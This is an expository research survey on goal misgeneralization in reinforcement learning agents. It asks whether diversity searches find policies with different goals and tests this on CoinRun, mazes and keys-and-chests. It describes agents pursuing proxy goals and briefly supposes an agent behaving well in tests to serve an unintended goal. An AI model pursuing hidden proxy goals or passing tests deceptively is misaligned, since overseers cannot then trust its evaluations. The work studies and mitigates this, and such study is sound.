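Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly how much remains open. Even someone who knows every optimal action in every state can't rule out a change of reward that leaves those actions optimal. One such change is *potential shaping*:

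R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and Φ assigns a number to each state, with zero for states that end the task. The added terms cancel along a trajectory, except for one that depends only on the starting state. An agent that gains a little reward for each step towards the coin and loses it for each step away can therefore have the same best policy as one that receives a reward of 1 on arrival.

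An observer who sees only trajectories knows even less. Skalse and colleagues show that trajectories barely constrain the reward in states that the optimal policy never visits. The main limit is that those states can't be so rewarding that an optimal policy would visit them. Even this limit doesn't apply in the invented level, because no action in a training level leads to a state with the coin somewhere else.

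Watching the agent in more environments can help identify its reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two suitably different environments or discount rates are typically enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if the agent maximises return plus an entropy bonus. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition for whether a set of experts is enough. But these results assume that the agent finds the best policy for the same reward in each environment. A trained network may get lost in an unfamiliar level, and a method that treats its mistakes as preferences will infer the wrong reward.

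### A representation that causes the choice

In the third account, a goal is the network's internal representation of some outcome. The representation must affect what the policy does, because a network can represent an outcome without acting to bring it about.

Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent illustrates the difference. It had an *actor*, which chose actions, and a *critic*, which estimated future return. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent touched the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent kept moving right and passed through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly expected it to stop there.

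Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither behaviour nor internal states can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. One of their objections is that a goal can be described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may have the goal of eating that piece, eating any cheese, or no longer being hungry, and adding conditions gives more candidates. Looking inside the network doesn't solve this problem, because the researcher still has to decide which goals to look for. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits the system.

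They are right that no finite set of tests picks out one final description of a goal. But a developer comparing upper-coin with upper-end mainly needs to know where each would go if the coin moved, and that question has an answer. The objection does mean that two policies can share a goal in one range of situations and have different goals in a wider one, so anyone who claims that their goals match should state the range.

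### Several motivations in one policy

All three accounts are easiest to apply if each policy has one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that doesn't. Langosco and colleagues had trained it in mazes with cheese in or near the top right-hand corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the same network went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others.

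Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner separated. Three measures of distance predicted the network's choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even when they controlled for the number of steps to it. An agent that only weighed the value of cheese against the length of the walk would ignore the straight-line distance, since it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several context-dependent goals and that seeing cheese nearby activates one of them.

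A single reward could still fit this behaviour, such as one that makes cheese worth more when it appears close on the screen. But with enough such conditions, a reward can be made to fit any policy, and it then predicts little beyond the behaviour it was fitted to.

One version of the agents-and-devices test lets the agent switch goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Orseau and colleagues tried this version on a trajectory that headed for one balloon, then turned towards another before reaching the first. The switching agent scored 30.3, compared with 64.5 for a device and 92.1 for an agent with a single fixed goal, where lower scores indicate a better fit. Without switching, the test would have classified this movement as a device.

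Goals can also form a continuum. Shah and colleagues describe a game in which an agent could learn to prefer shields to apples either always or only when monsters are around, and the agent they trained fell somewhere in between. A network in the invented level might make a three-step detour for the coin but not a ten-step one. In such cases, it makes more sense to compare the policies' choices over a series of levels that change gradually than to count the goals a search has found.

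### Four hard cases

The upper and lower routes are the easiest case. If upper-coin turns back and takes the lower route when the upper one is blocked, then on the behavioural account it has the same goal as lower-coin. A reward for the coin alone explains both policies. Adding a small bonus for being high up would also explain upper-coin's behaviour, but it isn't needed. On the internal account, the coin's position should guide both policies, and the choice of route should be a separate habit. If upper-coin instead keeps pushing against the barrier, it may value the upper route, or it may never have learned to turn back.

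Policies that touch different landmarks in 4-Goals more plausibly have different goals. When the landmarks' positions are fixed, touching landmark 2 is the same as going to a particular spot. When the positions vary, a policy that always touches landmark 2 has to go wherever it is, sometimes passing a nearer landmark that gives the same reward. With discounting, a reward for landmark 2 alone explains this behaviour better than the task reward does. Changing landmark 2's position in the network's internal representation should also redirect the policy. But if the policy went to another landmark when landmark 2 was missing, we could also describe its goal as touching any landmark, with a preference for landmark 2. RSPO found all four policies in the version with varying positions, so a diversity method can produce different goals when the training levels already distinguish them.

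In Monster-Hunt, one pair of agents eats apples and another chases the monster. The task reward explains both, because each agent does the best it can given what its partner does. One could test whether their goals differ by giving an apple-eater a partner that chases the monster. If the apple-eater joined the chase, the two policies would share a goal and differ only in what they expect from a partner. If it kept eating apples, its goal might be apples, or it might never have learned to chase. To look for the goal inside the network, one would have to change the represented position of the monster and see whether the agent moved towards it or away from it. Finding that position would not be enough, since an apple-eater also needs it to stay away.

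Talk of goals helps least with forward and backward running. A single reward for speed in either direction explains both policies, but so does a separate reward for each direction. If a steep slope slowed a forward runner, an agent with the goal of speed might run backward instead. But a policy that has learned only one gait can't do this whatever its goal, so its failure wouldn't help us identify that goal. The device explanation may be better here, because a gait is largely a repeated response to the current joint positions. We might find a representation of the direction of travel inside the network, or only a rhythmic pattern of activity.

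### The argument in premises

These cases suggest why a search for diverse policies may not be a search for diverse goals. The argument has three premises:

1. A diversity term compares policies only by what they do in the states that the search samples.
2. Those states come from the training distribution.
3. Two policies with different goals can behave identically throughout the training distribution.

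A diversity term therefore gives such policies the same score as two copies of one policy, even when their goals differ.

The first premise holds for distances that compare actions, trajectories, visited states or hand-picked descriptors, and for a classifier that predicts which policy produced a state. The work of Skalse and colleagues supports the third premise, since perfect knowledge of an optimal policy's trajectories leaves the reward outside those trajectories largely undetermined.

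Conversely, policies that behave differently can have the same goal. Upper-coin and lower-coin reach the same coin, and a hopping version of upper-coin would too. A diversity score, whether high or low, therefore isn't evidence of whether policies share a goal.

In the invented level, RSPO would make both mistakes. Suppose the stored policy is upper-end, with the action probabilities and threshold from the earlier example of RSPO's filter. An upper-coin trajectory then fails the novelty test although its policy has a new goal, and a lower-end trajectory passes although its policy has the old one. If RSPO then stores a lower-end policy that acts predictably and rarely takes the upper route, a coin-seeking policy's trajectories fail the test on both routes, and the next policy has to differ in some other way, such as by hopping.

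A search can still find a coin-seeker by chance, for instance because the second policy starts from different random parameters, but the diversity term doesn't make this more likely.

Real networks rarely behave exactly alike, so the novelty term could reward small differences caused by a different goal, but training would favour hopping because it raises the score much more. With the probabilities from the earlier hopping example, a coin-seeker that departs from the stored policy's preferred action 5 per cent of the time in one state raises its average novelty score by 0.23. A single hop adds 4.6 and is probably easier to learn.

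### Sampling states where the goals part

The second premise describes common practice, but a designer need not follow it. An action-based distance needs states but no rewards, so the designer could add levels with the coin in the wrong place to the sample and compare the policies' actions there. Upper-coin and upper-end would choose different actions in those levels, and the diversity term would reward the difference. The objection therefore succeeds completely for this pair of goals.

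This approach requires knowing which features to separate. A coin in the middle of the level separates "reach the coin" from "reach the end", but it doesn't separate "reach the wall" from "keep moving right". Thinking of all the features is harder than making enough levels to separate them. If eight features always coincide in training, three levels can separate every pair, provided that each level puts half the features on the left and half on the right, and no two features are on the same side in all three.

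A policy that differs from upper-end in the added levels may also be incompetent there. For example, it could run in circles whenever the coin was out of place and lose no reward for doing so. The designer could use the agents-and-devices test to discard such policies afterwards. Rewarding the agent for reaching the coin in the added levels would keep the policies competent there, but it would also train them all to seek the coin. That is useful if the designer wants a coin-seeker, but not if the designer wants to see what else the agent could have learned.

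### Branching on parameters instead of behaviour

Ridge Rider does not rely on the first premise, because it branches along directions in parameter space and never compares behaviour. Whether it could separate goals depends on how the network combines its inputs. Two toy losses, made up for this reference and not taken from any published experiment, show both possibilities.

Suppose a network receives a feature x₁ = 1 from the coin and a feature x₂ = s from the end wall, and the two always occur together in training. The number s is the strength of the wall's signal relative to the coin's. A higher output means a stronger tendency to approach and lowers the loss, and all the parameters start at zero. In the first network, both features feed one hidden unit through weights w₁ and w₂, and a third weight a connects this unit to the output:

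L = −a(w₁ + s·w₂)

The Hessian for the parameters (a, w₁, w₂) is

| | a | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −1 | −s |
| w₁ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| w₂ | −s | 0 | 0 |

Its eigenvalues are −√(1 + s²), 0 and √(1 + s²), so there is only one direction of negative curvature. For s = 2 this direction is (0.71, 0.32, 0.63), which increases the weights on both features together. The coin then supplies a fifth of the output and the wall supplies the rest. Following the ridge the opposite way reverses all three signs and gives the same output. Raising w₁ by 2 while lowering w₂ by 1 would separate the features, but it leaves w₁ + 2w₂ unchanged. The loss is completely flat in that direction, so there is no negative curvature for Ridge Rider to follow.

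In the second network, each feature has its own hidden unit:

L = −(a₁w₁ + s·a₂w₂)

The negative eigenvalues are now −1 and −s. The ridge at −1 changes only the coin's weights, a₁ and w₁, and the ridge at −s changes only the wall's. If s = 2, the curvatures are those of the earlier saddle-point example, in which gradient descent strongly favoured the sharper direction, so ordinary training would usually produce a wall-seeker. Ridge Rider would follow both ridges and produce a coin-seeker as well, without seeing a single level in which the two goals part. (Neither loss has a minimum, but adding fourth-power terms would give it one without changing the Hessian at the start.)

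If s = 1, the two eigenvalues are equal and separation is not guaranteed, because the solver can return any pair of combined directions. For example, one direction might increase all four weights, while the other increases a₁ and w₁ and decreases a₂ and w₂. Each direction produces a policy that responds equally to the coin and the wall, because the product of two negative weights is positive.

Adding hidden units to the first network doesn't turn it into the second, because as long as every unit receives both features, each one adds a ridge with the same eigenvalue and the same mixture of the two features. Separate ridges require the network to have separate paths when the search branches. Trained networks may have such paths. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels at one layer of the maze network tracked the cheese, but those channels had formed by the end of training, and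 Ridge Rider starts near the beginning.

The first premise therefore isn't true of every search method. In a favourable network, Ridge Rider could find goals that behavioural distances miss, but it would return two policies that look identical in training, and someone would still have to find out which policy had which goal.

### Moving the candidates apart

The most direct way to identify an agent's goal is to build a situation in which each candidate goal would lead to a different action. In the invented level, a tester could put the coin to the left of the start and let the agent pass through the wall on the right. An agent that seeks the coin will go left, one that seeks the wall will stop at the wall, and one that keeps moving right will pass through it. Putting the coin behind the agent also keeps the agent from touching it by accident on the way to the end.

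The test needs controls for competence, such as changing the level in ways that shouldn't matter. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in performance. An agent whose real habit was to move right would have failed in the reflected grids.

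Choosing test situations well can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can rewire an environment at will. The experimenter finds the state an agent values most by pairing up the states and letting the agent either stay where it is or move to the partner state. Each experiment halves the number of candidates, so seven are enough for 100 states. After finding the least valued state in a similar way, the experimenter offers the agent a choice between a third state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter then adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows how much it values the third state.

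Few experimenters have this much control. In a more realistic simulation, Amin and Singh could only place walls in a 10 × 10 grid where one state had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. When they observed the agent in only one maze, their best estimate of the rewards was off by more than 5 for at least one state. Several well-chosen mazes can narrow the possibilities, as long as the agent is competent in all of them.

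### Costly detours

A choice between two outcomes shows which one an agent prefers, but not by how much. Researchers can measure the strength of the preference by making one outcome harder to obtain.

Amin and Singh give an example in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a state x. This could be explained by a reward at x alone, or by a large reward at x and a smaller one at a state y along the way. They then change the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the agent goes to y and stays, there must be a reward at y. With γ = 0.9 and distances of exactly 11 and 4 steps, that reward must be at least 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, of the reward at x.

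The same method could distinguish a habit from a preference in the invented level. Suppose a tester makes the upper route five steps longer and the policy still takes it. At γ = 0.99 the detour reduces the return by 4.9 per cent, so the choice is optimal only under a reward that gives at least that much extra for the upper route. If the policy still goes up when the detour is 100 steps long and reduces the return by 63 per cent, a fixed habit is the more plausible explanation. The tester should vary the number of steps separately from the straight-line distance, because Mini and colleagues' network responded to both.

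A choice between equally short paths can reveal an agent's weak attractions. Arghal and colleagues gave their agent two such paths to the goal, one of which contained a key that opened nothing. The agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. In a different grid with a useless key and no door, it picked up the key in only 17 per cent of runs, although three-quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. An attraction that decides between equal options may therefore have little effect when the options are not equally good. The agent also reached the goal slightly less often with the key present, in 71 per cent of runs compared with 76 per cent in a matched grid without it.

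### Intervening on representations

Arghal and colleagues emphasise two weaknesses of behavioural tests. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability, and an agent with an unintended goal might behave well in a test because doing so serves that goal. They therefore trained *probes*, small models that predict something about the situation from a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map that included the positions of the agent and the goal. Such a map helps to separate errors from preferences. If the network represents the coin as being in the wrong square and the agent goes there, the agent has misjudged the position and may well have the intended goal.

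An intervention shows whether the policy uses the information that a probe detects. Mini and colleagues ran their network on one maze while replacing the activity of the 11 cheese-tracking channels with values from another maze. The network's preferred action at the point of choice changed in 11 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

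They also set a single activation, out of 32,768 at that layer, to a large positive value. The network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also encode its location. Subtracting the activity associated with cheese made the network less likely to seek it, but adding more of that activity had no effect. The results suggest that the network does represent a goal, but the representation is spread over many parts, so editing any one of them gives only partial control.

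To apply this to the invented level, a tester could find the activity that tracks the coin and edit it while the real coin stays at the end. Upper-coin should turn towards the edited position, and upper-end should continue as before. Finding that activity still requires images of levels with the coin in different places, so this test also depends on someone having thought of the coin as a possible goal. If a policy doesn't turn, it may be ignoring the coin, or the tester may have missed the relevant channels.

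## Tests on tasks where agents learn the wrong goal

Researchers have built several tasks in which ordinary training usually produces a competent agent with an unintended goal. These tasks would be good tests for methods that search for diverse policies, because at least two goals are known to fit the training reward, so an experimenter can check whether a search finds both.

### Coins, cheese and keys

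Langosco and colleagues used four tasks based on Procgen, a set of simple video games with automatically generated levels. They trained agents with PPO on screen images, usually for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, and then changed the levels:

| Task | Training levels | Test levels | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Went to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin |
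| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow line in a random place | Yellow gem and red line | Went to the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

Behaviour in each task was consistent across several random seeds. The 89 per cent figure comes from 102 trials and excludes cases where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

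In the keys and chests game, the agent earns a reward only for opening a chest, which uses up one key. Keys are scarce in training, so it makes sense to pick up every one. In the test, half of the keys are useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

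Agents in CoinRun often touch the coin by accident, so the number of coins they collect is a poor guide to their goal. In the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, a policy that only ran and jumped to the right got a randomly placed coin in 55.5 per cent of levels. A trained agent got it in 59.1 per cent, perhaps only because it was better at avoiding obstacles. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that its CoinRun agent did not represent the coin internally. But Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so they may not have ignored it completely.

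A few exceptions in training can change what the agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels, agents were much more likely to pursue it in the test. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, and their agent collected coins anywhere. Agents needed more variation in the maze with cheese. As Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, the agent found it more often in the test, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

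### A thousand agents and one rare preference

In the maze with a yellow line, agents seem to prefer colour to shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents, tested them in over 10 million episodes, and found a less general explanation for this.

They first noticed that the original test favoured the gem. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem invisible only about 20 per cent of the time. So they built a simpler 5 × 5 maze with pure colours and no dead ends. A training run in this maze took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor (GPU), compared with 40 hours in the original.

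Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first. Agents heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so reaching one object first in 80 per cent of episodes counted as a full preference. The researchers measured competence by average episode length. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object, and a random agent needed 96.

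The first 100 agents differed only in their random seeds. Most of them strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, but several competent agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

The likely reason is that computers store an image's colours in separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow combines red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents relying on the green channel went to the green line, while those relying on the red channel went to the gem. When agents had to choose between a red line and a green one on a plain black background, they split about evenly. That choice explained 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly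 they preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so the colour channel is probably only part of the explanation.

Changing only the random seed therefore produced competent policies with different preferences. To look for rarer preferences, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three color channels. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair. Only one of the highly capable agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The researchers also found other unique agents and describe such outliers as occurring on a scale of 1 in 500.

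A 1-in-500 goal gives a baseline for judging diversity methods. The chance that n independent runs include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/500)ⁿ

This reaches 95 per cent at n = 1,497. About 1,500 runs would take 1,000 GPU hours in the simple maze and 60,000 in the original one. A diversity method that reliably found the same goal within 20 policies would save nearly all of that compute.

The rate is very uncertain because it rests on one agent in 512. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval extends from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from about 275 to 60,000. The researchers also found this agent by looking for anything unusual across many measurements, so a particular preference chosen in advance could easily be rarer.

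### Goals left over from earlier training

Training history, like the random seed, can affect which goal an agent learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) varied what agents had learned before their final task. They trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, each with a different training history. Some learned to find one object, such as a red cross, while others learned to find one object and then another. In some histories, the mazes also contained a distractor that earned no reward.

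They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and gave each object a score for each agent. The predicted probability that an agent chooses object A over object B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A)))

For the 108 agents trained without distractors, these scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back from fitting. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although training had not required this.

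Shape affected these choices more than colour did, the reverse of Langosco and colleagues' result. Brown and Young used different mazes and objects, and trained only one agent for each history. The colour channels mattered a lot in the earlier study, so neither result is good evidence that agents generally prefer colour or shape.

Values learned in the first stage often survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's score is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal reaches a target score. Suppose the target is 4, all values start at zero, and every feature is equally easy to learn:

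| Training history | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring | 2 | 0 | 2 |

After learning to find a red cross, the agent gives a red ring a score of 2. The second stage of training adds 2 more, split between "red" and "ring". The agent can now find red rings, but given a blue cross and a blue ring, it would choose the cross about 2.7 times as often as the ring. An agent trained only on red rings would prefer the blue ring.

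In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and learning about one feature can affect another. The model predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives tested, though a version that ignored the order of training came close.

These results suggest that a developer could search for different goals by first training several agents on different tasks and then training them all on the task of interest. The agents might end up equally good at it but keep different preferences. Brown and Young didn't test this as a search method, and the developer would still have to choose earlier tasks that encourage relevant goals.

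### The closest tests of a diversity search

Literature searches up to October 2026 found no study that ran a diversity-seeking reinforcement learning method on CoinRun, the mazes, or keys and chests and then counted the goals of the resulting policies. Such a study may exist. The closest experiments used labelled images, learned several reward functions, or sought diversity for another purpose.

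Parker-Holder and colleagues tested an extension of Ridge Rider, their method of branching along eigenvectors of the Hessian, on Colored MNIST. The task is to label handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. The misleading cue is colour, which matches the label in 80 per cent of images in one training set, 90 per cent in another, and only 10 per cent in the test set. A classifier that relies on colour alone therefore scores 85 per cent in training and 10 per cent in testing, while one that recognises the digits perfectly scores 75 per cent in both.

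| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.8% |
| Ridge Rider extension | 65.5% | 58.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 69.7% | 65.7% |

Invariant risk minimization looks for a rule that works equally well in every training set. The Ridge Rider extension similarly learns features for which the two training sets share an eigenvector with about the same negative eigenvalue, then follows that direction. Colour is more reliable in one set than in the other, so a direction that depends on colour should have different curvature in the two.

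The extension avoided the misleading cue, but it used two sets of labelled examples. It also searched for one solution that both sets shared, whereas a developer who wants a list of possible goals would need both the colour rule and the digit rule. In CoinRun with the coin always at the end, there is no second training set in which the coin and the end of the level are related differently.

In Colored MNIST, a reward floor could also remove the intended solution. If accuracy were the reward, a floor at 90 per cent of the colour rule's score would be 76.5 per cent, which even perfect digit recognition could not reach.

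The 2023 paper *CoinRun* comes closer to listing rival goals by testing ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which looks for several reward functions that fit the same training data. The agent trained on ordinary levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mostly right for 50 steps in each and receiving no reward information. From the images, ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

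A "prudent" agent trained on the average of the two reward functions. For another agent, a person saw an example of what each function rewarded and picked the one that rewarded the coin. That agent then trained for 100,000 steps in the new levels with that function as its reward. The table gives the share of levels in which each agent got the coin.

| Agent | Got the coin |
|---|---|
| Only moves and jumps right | 55.50% |
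| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both functions | 65.42% |
| ACE, function chosen by a person | 71.70% |

ACE used unlabeled levels where the two goals require different behavior. This supports the earlier argument that a search needs such levels in its sample, but there was no version of ACE without them for comparison. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. ACE's developers ran the tests themselves, and the algorithm is proprietary, so an independent team would have difficulty checking the result. The paper also describes only one agent of each kind, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

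Reward-randomization methods use a set of rewards that someone has to write by hand. ACE's two reward functions could serve as that set instead. A developer could train a separate policy on each function, or use GX-Chen and colleagues' method to train one policy on both, although their experiments didn't include any of these tasks.

*Diversify & Conquer* (2023) also trains several models to disagree. The models are classifiers that estimate how similar a state is to the desired outcome, and they make statistically independent predictions in regions the agent has not explored. The algorithm uses their disagreement to choose new places for the agent to reach. This makes exploration more efficient, but the agent still pursues one known outcome. Listing rival goals would require keeping the classifiers separate and training a policy on each.

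### How rare the revealing levels can be

A reward floor can admit the wrong goal even when some training levels penalise it. Suppose the coin is out of place in a share p of levels. An agent that heads for the right-hand end earns 1 in ordinary levels and, if we ignore accidental contact with the coin, nothing in the others. Its expected return is

J = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p

An agent that always gets the coin earns 1. The end-seeker therefore meets a floor of 0.9 whenever p is at most 0.1, but its return falls to 0 in levels where the coin is always out of place.

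Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this result. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If the true goal and the proxy goal require different behavior in a fraction p of training levels, and p ≤ ε, then training may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy. Pursuing the proxy lowers the return by at most 1 in each of those levels, so it lowers the average return by at most p. The theorem doesn't establish which of the allowed policies training will find.

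The researchers propose minimising *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets. In *minimax regret*, an adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy trains to reduce it. The end-seeker has a regret of 1 in every level with a displaced coin, so the adversary would choose those levels even if they were very rare in the original set.

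They also prove that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum earns a return within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels. A policy that sees the whole level can, in principle, act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in each level, and so at most ε on average over any mix. The proof assumes an ideal adversary, although a weaker bound holds for an imperfect one. The approach also needs access to levels where the goals lead to different behavior, and a correct reward in those levels.

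Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid mazes. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and reaching the dish was the proxy goal. The third was a version of keys and chests. The researchers compared ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels with methods that store high-regret levels and train on them more often.

Agents given ordinary training pursued the proxy unless it differed from the right goal in at least about 10 per cent of levels in the corner and keys tasks, or about 1 per cent in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods produced agents that learned the right goal when the two goals differed in 1 per cent of levels. The strongest method, which also edited stored levels and calculated regret exactly, worked in every task at every share of such levels above zero, down to 0.001 per cent. Exact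 calculation is rarely possible outside simple mazes, and when the same method had to estimate regret from past returns, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys task. When the goals differed in no levels, the methods failed unless their edits could create levels where they did.

The share needed to change an agent's goal therefore depends heavily on the task, and 2 per cent was enough for a large improvement in CoinRun. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies language-model agents that learn when to use a tool. It reports that misleading cues in the prompt largely stopped affecting the choice of tool once their correlation with the task fell below about 80 per cent. Correlation is a different measure from p, but this result too suggests that agents can keep following a proxy despite a fair number of exceptions.

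Unlike a developer who wants only the intended goal, a diversity search also has to keep the policy that pursues the wrong one. With a floor of 0.9, the search needs some training levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour, so that a behavioural distance can separate the policies, but no more than 10 per cent, so that the end-seeker still qualifies. Even then, the difference may be too small to affect the search. If the goals lead to different behaviour in 5 per cent of levels, the other 95 per cent add nothing to the distance between the two policies.

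To find varied policies that all pursue the coin, one could apply the floor to each level separately. Requiring 0.9 in every level would exclude the end-seeker at any p above zero and still allow both the upper and lower routes.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The missing experiment would compare a diversity method with random seeds on one of these tasks. A small version of CoinRun would work well if a training run took minutes instead of the roughly 30 GPU hours that Langosco and colleagues needed. Both approaches should get the same total computing time, including time spent tuning the diversity method. At 40 minutes a run, 1,000 GPU hours would be enough for 1,500 seeds, while a method that took twice as long per policy would produce 750 policies.

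All policies would train with the coin at the end of every level, and the experimenter would vary only the states used to measure distance:

| States used for distance | Can they separate the two goals? | Expected number of goals found |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | No | About the same as with random seeds |
| Training levels and levels with a new background | No | About the same as with random seeds |
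| Training levels and levels with a displaced coin | Yes | More than with random seeds |

The added levels would give no task reward. The new backgrounds are a control, since any unfamiliar levels might make policies more varied. With an action-based distance, the experimenter could record images of the added levels once and compare the policies' choices on them, while a state distance would require every policy to play those levels. Both distances are worth trying, given the weaknesses of action-based ones.

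Another option is to measure the distance between the networks' internal activity, but this might not help in CoinRun. If Trinh and colleagues are right that the trained network does not represent the coin, two such networks could differ internally in many ways unrelated to the coin.

The final test would use new levels with the coin well away from the path to the end, such as behind the starting point. The experimenter would discard any policies that were incompetent on these levels. For the remaining policies, Brown and Young's pairwise scores would show whether each preferred the coin, the wall or the right-hand side. The experimenter should choose this list of goals before the test, and should repeat the test with an invisible coin to measure how often the policies touch the coin by accident.

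Policies from one diversity search are not independent, so each search should count as a single result. If 1 in 500 training runs learns a particular goal, ten runs with random seeds have a 2 per cent chance of including it. If each of 20 ten-policy searches had the same 2 per cent chance, the probability that five or more would find the goal would be less than 1 in 20,000. The true rate of coin-seekers in CoinRun is unknown, so it would first have to be measured using the seed runs.

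Repeating the experiment with the coin moved in 5 per cent of training levels would also be useful. Ordinary training would then probably produce coin-seekers, and the search would have to find the end-seeker, which would still meet the floor of 0.9.

If the search found more goals using training levels alone, small differences in behaviour on those levels must reveal more about goals than the earlier argument assumes. If it found no additional goals even when the sample included levels with displaced coins, the obstacle would probably be the training, because the diversity term would reward the right difference but the policies would learn easier ways to satisfy it.
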